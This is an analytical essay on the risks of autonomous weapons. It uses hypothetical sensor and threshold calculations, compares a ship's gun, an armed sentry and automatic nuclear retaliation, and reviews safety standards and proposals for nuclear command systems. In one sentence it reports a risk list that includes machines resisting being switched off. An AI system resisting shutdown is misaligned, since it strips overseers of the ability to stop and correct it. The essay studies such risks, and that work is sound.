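An army that doesn't count its weapon's mistakes is missing several numbers, and some matter far more than others. To find out which matter most, we can combine the threshold formula with the example of two warning sensors and change one assumption at a time. All the figures are hypothetical.

### The combined calculation

In the earlier example, one watch in 10,000 contains a real attack, and two independent sensors each detect 99 per cent of attacks and have a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If both report an attack and nobody is deceiving them, the probability that it is real is 0.990. If the stakes are equal and the extra weight on killing, k, is 10, the certainty threshold is 0.909, so firing meets it.

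| What changes | Chance that the attack is real | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.990 | 0.909 | Passes |
| Each sensor detects only 90% of attacks | 0.988 | 0.909 | Passes |
| k doubles to 20 | 0.990 | 0.952 | Passes |
| Attacks are ten times rarer | 0.907 | 0.909 | Just fails |
| Each sensor's false alarm rate is 1% | 0.495 | 0.909 | Fails |
| 10% of one sensor's false alarms also trip the other | 0.495 | 0.909 | Fails |
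| Somebody deceives both sensors on one quiet watch in 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.909 | Fails |

In the starting case, there are about 98 real double alarms for every false one, and the threshold requires only ten, which leaves a margin of a factor of nearly ten. Doubling k cuts that margin by a factor of two, and the less sensitive sensors cut it by only about 1.2. But a tenfold rise in each sensor's false alarm rate cuts it by a factor of 100, because the chance that both err is the square of the chance that one does. Deception on one quiet watch in 1,000 cuts it by a factor of about 1,000.

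We can also ask how far each input could move by itself before firing failed the test.

| Input | Starting value | Firing fails if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that each sensor detects | 99% | below about 32% |
| k | 10 | above 98 |
| Watches with a real attack | 1 in 10,000 | rarer than 1 in 98,000 |
| Each sensor's false alarm rate | 0.1% | above 0.31% |
| One sensor's false alarms that also trip the other | 0.1% | above 0.98% |
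| Quiet watches on which somebody deceives both sensors | none | more than 1 in 114,000 |

Small failures of independence or integrity reverse the verdict, while a much less sensitive sensor or a much stricter view of killing does not. Two sensors that each detected 32 per cent of attacks would together confirm only one attack in ten, leaving a ship almost undefended, but when both did raise an alarm, it would still be believable.

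Those failures are also the hardest to measure beforehand. If a sensor detects the attack in each of three tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it detects more than 32 per cent of attacks, provided that the tests resemble real attacks. Showing that less than 1 per cent of its false alarms coincide with one from the other sensor takes about 300 false alarms without any overlap. At one false alarm in 1,000 watches, that requires 300,000 watches, which a navy with 1,000 pairs of sensors and one watch a day could collect in 300 days. But quiet watches can't set a similar limit on how often deception would trip both sensors.

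Changing one input at a time makes the case for firing look more robust than it is. Suppose that attacks are half as common as the weapon's owner thinks, that each sensor's false alarm rate is twice as high, and that k should have been 20. Firing would still be justified with any one of these errors, but together they lower the chance of a real attack to 0.925 and raise the threshold for firing to 0.952, so firing is no longer justified.

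### Three weapons and five conditions

The calculation covers certainty and integrity but not the other three conditions. In comparisons of real types of weapon, the weakest condition is the one that would remain most doubtful after the owner had improved everything else.

| Condition | Ship's gun facing a missile | Armed sentry facing a person | Automatic nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Strong: the crew have seconds | Weakest: there is time to ask a person | Doubtful: people can retaliate later |
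| Certainty | Weakest: an airliner may be nearby | Poor: a body's shape reveals little about intent | Poor: nobody knows the base rate |
| Integrity | Fair: most decoys only waste ammunition | Poor: an enemy can send someone harmless | Weakest: one forgery could start a war |
| Control | Strong: a fixed sector and a cable to the gun | Fair: the gun stays in one place | Poor: nobody can recall the missiles |
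| Accountability | Fair: a known captain and a recorder on board | Depends on the state that owns the gun | Poor: those who should answer may be dead |

The frigate's gun has the strongest justification. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that more than 30 countries have air, rocket or missile defences that can fire automatically under supervision. He considers their value clear because a mass attack could overwhelm human operators. These weapons target objects, and their crews can physically disable them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a single standard of control for every weapon, since less strict control may be enough for some rocket and missile defences.

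Certainty is still a problem near an air route, where the gun might mistake a 200-seat airliner for a missile. The earlier threshold of 0.99 applies there, which means odds of 100 to one. The two-sensor alarm gives odds of only 98 to one, so it narrowly fails. If an attack came on one watch in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the odds would be about 9,900 to one and the alarm would pass easily. So the captain would gain more from learning what else is flying nearby and how often the enemy attacks than from a slightly better radar. Deception worries her less, because firing at a decoy kills nobody.

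An armed sentry also has trouble being certain that someone is an attacker. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who approach the fence is an attacker. Each of the sentry's two sensors flags 90 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of everybody else. One in ten of these false alarms occurs on both sensors, because both react to the same long object in a person's hand. When both sensors flag someone, the chance that the person is an attacker is about 45 per cent. The British disarmament group Article 36 (2019) wants states to prohibit weapons that use sensors to target people, partly because of the risk of hitting the wrong people.

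Better sensors might solve that problem, but they would weaken the argument that the sentry has to fire by itself. A sensor that recognises an attacker at 300 metres instead of 100 gives a person more time to approve the shot. Scharre calls the military value of a fully autonomous weapon against people "questionable, at best", because an attacker on foot can't get far in the time it takes to ask a human. He adds that charging a position in waves on foot has not been effective since the invention of the machine gun. A man with a rocket launcher is still a hard case, but he justifies at most switching on automatic fire during an assault.

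Automatic nuclear retaliation does badly on every condition. Its threshold is extremely high because a retaliatory strike can't stop warheads already on their way. If the strike had a 1 per cent chance of preventing the harm, at equal stakes and with k at 10, the weapon would need odds of 1,000 to one. Its defenders will say that the benefit is deterrence. If we grant that, and also that a small nuclear state really could lose everyone able to order retaliation, necessity might hold for that state.

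The integrity premise would still fail, because the system deters only if the state announces it, and announcing it invites forgery. If each watch lasts a day, one successful deception of both sensors every 300 years would bring the starting case below the more lenient threshold of ten to one. The owner can't learn from the first mistake, and no test could show that such deceptions are that rare.

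### How practitioners rank the weaknesses

Safety engineers who work on American weapons don't try to calculate how often the software will be wrong. They follow the military standard MIL-STD-882E, which also requires them to assess the hazards of autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Engineers can't estimate the reliability of software the way they do for hardware, according to a passage of the standard quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools. Instead, they rank software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. In the matrix that Whitford reproduces, both autonomous and semi-autonomous software are in the highest class if they could cause a catastrophe. Smith explains that engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of software in this class, and test its safety in depth.

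The standard counts any accidental death as a catastrophe, so all three weapons belong in the same class. That is a good reason to examine them all carefully, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The analysis is also better for finding faults than for finding ways an enemy could deceive the weapon. Engineers could read every line of code without learning how easily an enemy can fool two sensors that work as designed.

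Engineers use fault trees, which are diagrams of how separate failures combine to cause an accident. Smith says that they typically assume in these diagrams that the software will fail. This assumption is stricter than the calculation above. If two sensors shared a program, the same caution would mean treating every false alarm from one as a false alarm from both. The chance that a double alarm is real would then be 9 per cent, the same as with one sensor.

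In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from climate science to rate risks by severity and likelihood. Their illustrative matrix rates an event of the greatest severity as a "low" risk whenever its likelihood is under 20 per cent. An accidental nuclear launch would get that rating whether its probability was one in a million or one in six. They present the matrix as a starting point, and propose raising a rating when the knowledge behind it is weak. A small chance of hitting the wrong target, estimated from weak knowledge, could then get the same rating as a likelier attack on the weapon's software, estimated from strong knowledge.

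This correction is valuable because it penalises an owner who merely assumes that two sensors are independent. But the example treats the enemy's attack as the better understood danger, and for most weapons the opposite is more likely. An owner can run more trials to find out how often the weapon picks the wrong target, whereas the enemy has good reason to hide what he can do. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives deception even less prominence. Its summary lists eight risks, from opaque decisions to machines that resist being switched off, and none of them involves an enemy.

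Scharre ranks weapons by the damage they could do after they start to fail and before a person can correct them. That damage depends on a weapon's power, range, ammunition and rate of fire, and on how many copies share the same flaw. He would probably put the three weapons in the same order, with nuclear retaliation the most dangerous and the ship's gun the least, but he would base that order on control rather than integrity. For example, he argues that if an army cut a drone's radio link to keep hackers out, malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and the army would have given up its means of stopping the drone. Cutting the link could therefore make a failure less likely but much more harmful.

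He also doubts that anyone can estimate rare accidents well. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If experts disagreed that widely about how often an enemy would deceive both sensors, even the lowest estimate would be too high for the weapon to pass.

Good institutions can make up for some of this ignorance. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and as of 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre thinks that whole armed forces in many countries could not match this. Even people who handle nuclear weapons make serious mistakes. In 2007, an American bomber carried six nuclear weapons between two bases without its crew knowing.

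Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical limit for nuclear command systems, such as less than one accidental launch in 10 million years. They borrow their method from the regulation of nuclear power stations. Analysts start with something that could go wrong, such as software reporting a threat that doesn't exist, and multiply its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails. The European Leadership Network (2025) also calls for thresholds for bringing AI into nuclear command systems.

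Suppose that software reports a nonexistent threat once in 20 years, and that a backup system, the operators and the national leader each miss one such error in 100. The risk of an accidental launch is then one in 20 million a year, which meets the limit. If the operators trust the backup system and miss half of the errors that it misses, the risk is one in 400,000 a year, 25 times the limit. Automatic retaliation would remove the operators and the leader, raising the risk to one in 2,000 a year. As in the two-sensor example, the result depends mostly on whether the safeguards fail independently.

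Researchers could measure part of that dependence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, Saltini and Pan propose testing the AI together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both. They concede that countries may find they can't calculate the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promising to keep a human in the loop isn't enough.

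### Can accuracy make up for less control?

Suppose a government can choose between two weapons. The first would wrongly kill 10 people in a campaign, but nobody could stop it after launch. The second would wrongly kill 14, but a supervisor could call it off. The threshold formula doesn't settle the choice, because it has no term for control or accountability. Someone has to decide whether control and accountability are ways of reducing wrongful deaths or requirements that hold even if more people are wrongly killed.

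*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* takes the first view. It argues that objections in principle lose much of their force if responsible use of the weapons can reduce harm, and that commanders remain responsible for them anyway. Blanchard and colleagues also allow a trade, and borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to describe it:

(interference with a principle × importance of that principle) / (benefit of the weapon × importance of that benefit)

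The higher the result, the less risk a community should tolerate. The paper puts no numbers into the formula because any numbers could look arbitrary, and says that a community may sacrifice a principle to some extent but never eliminate it. But nothing in the ratio prevents a community from eliminating a principle. A government that claims a large enough benefit can push the result as close to zero as it likes, just as exaggerating a catastrophe lowers the certainty threshold.

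Others treat control and accountability as requirements. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, lists 565 questions for engineers and commanders under 13 headings. Under one heading, a human must be legally accountable for the system at all times. The test for necessity is more flexible. It is whether autonomy brings a military advantage that matches its added risk, and an armed sentry might pass it even if no particular shot was necessary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Congress also stated in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

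The Pentagon seems more willing to give up control for speed in conventional war. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine to say that faster warfare and its adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

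Even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has a reason to insist on some control, because the figure of ten wrongful killings is an estimate. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the first weapon has a hidden flaw and would kill 200 people before it ran out of ammunition. The second has the same chance of a flaw, but its supervisor would stop it after 30 deaths. The expected number of wrongful deaths is then 29 for the first weapon and about 16 for the second. Control prevents the most deaths when the accuracy estimate is wrong, so a high estimate is a weak reason to give up control. Over many missions, accountability also helps by revealing whether the true figure is ten or 200.

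This argument weakens as the evidence improves. If tens of thousands of realistic trials had confirmed the figure of ten and an enemy could not interfere, choosing the supervised weapon would mean accepting four more wrongful deaths so that a person could intervene.
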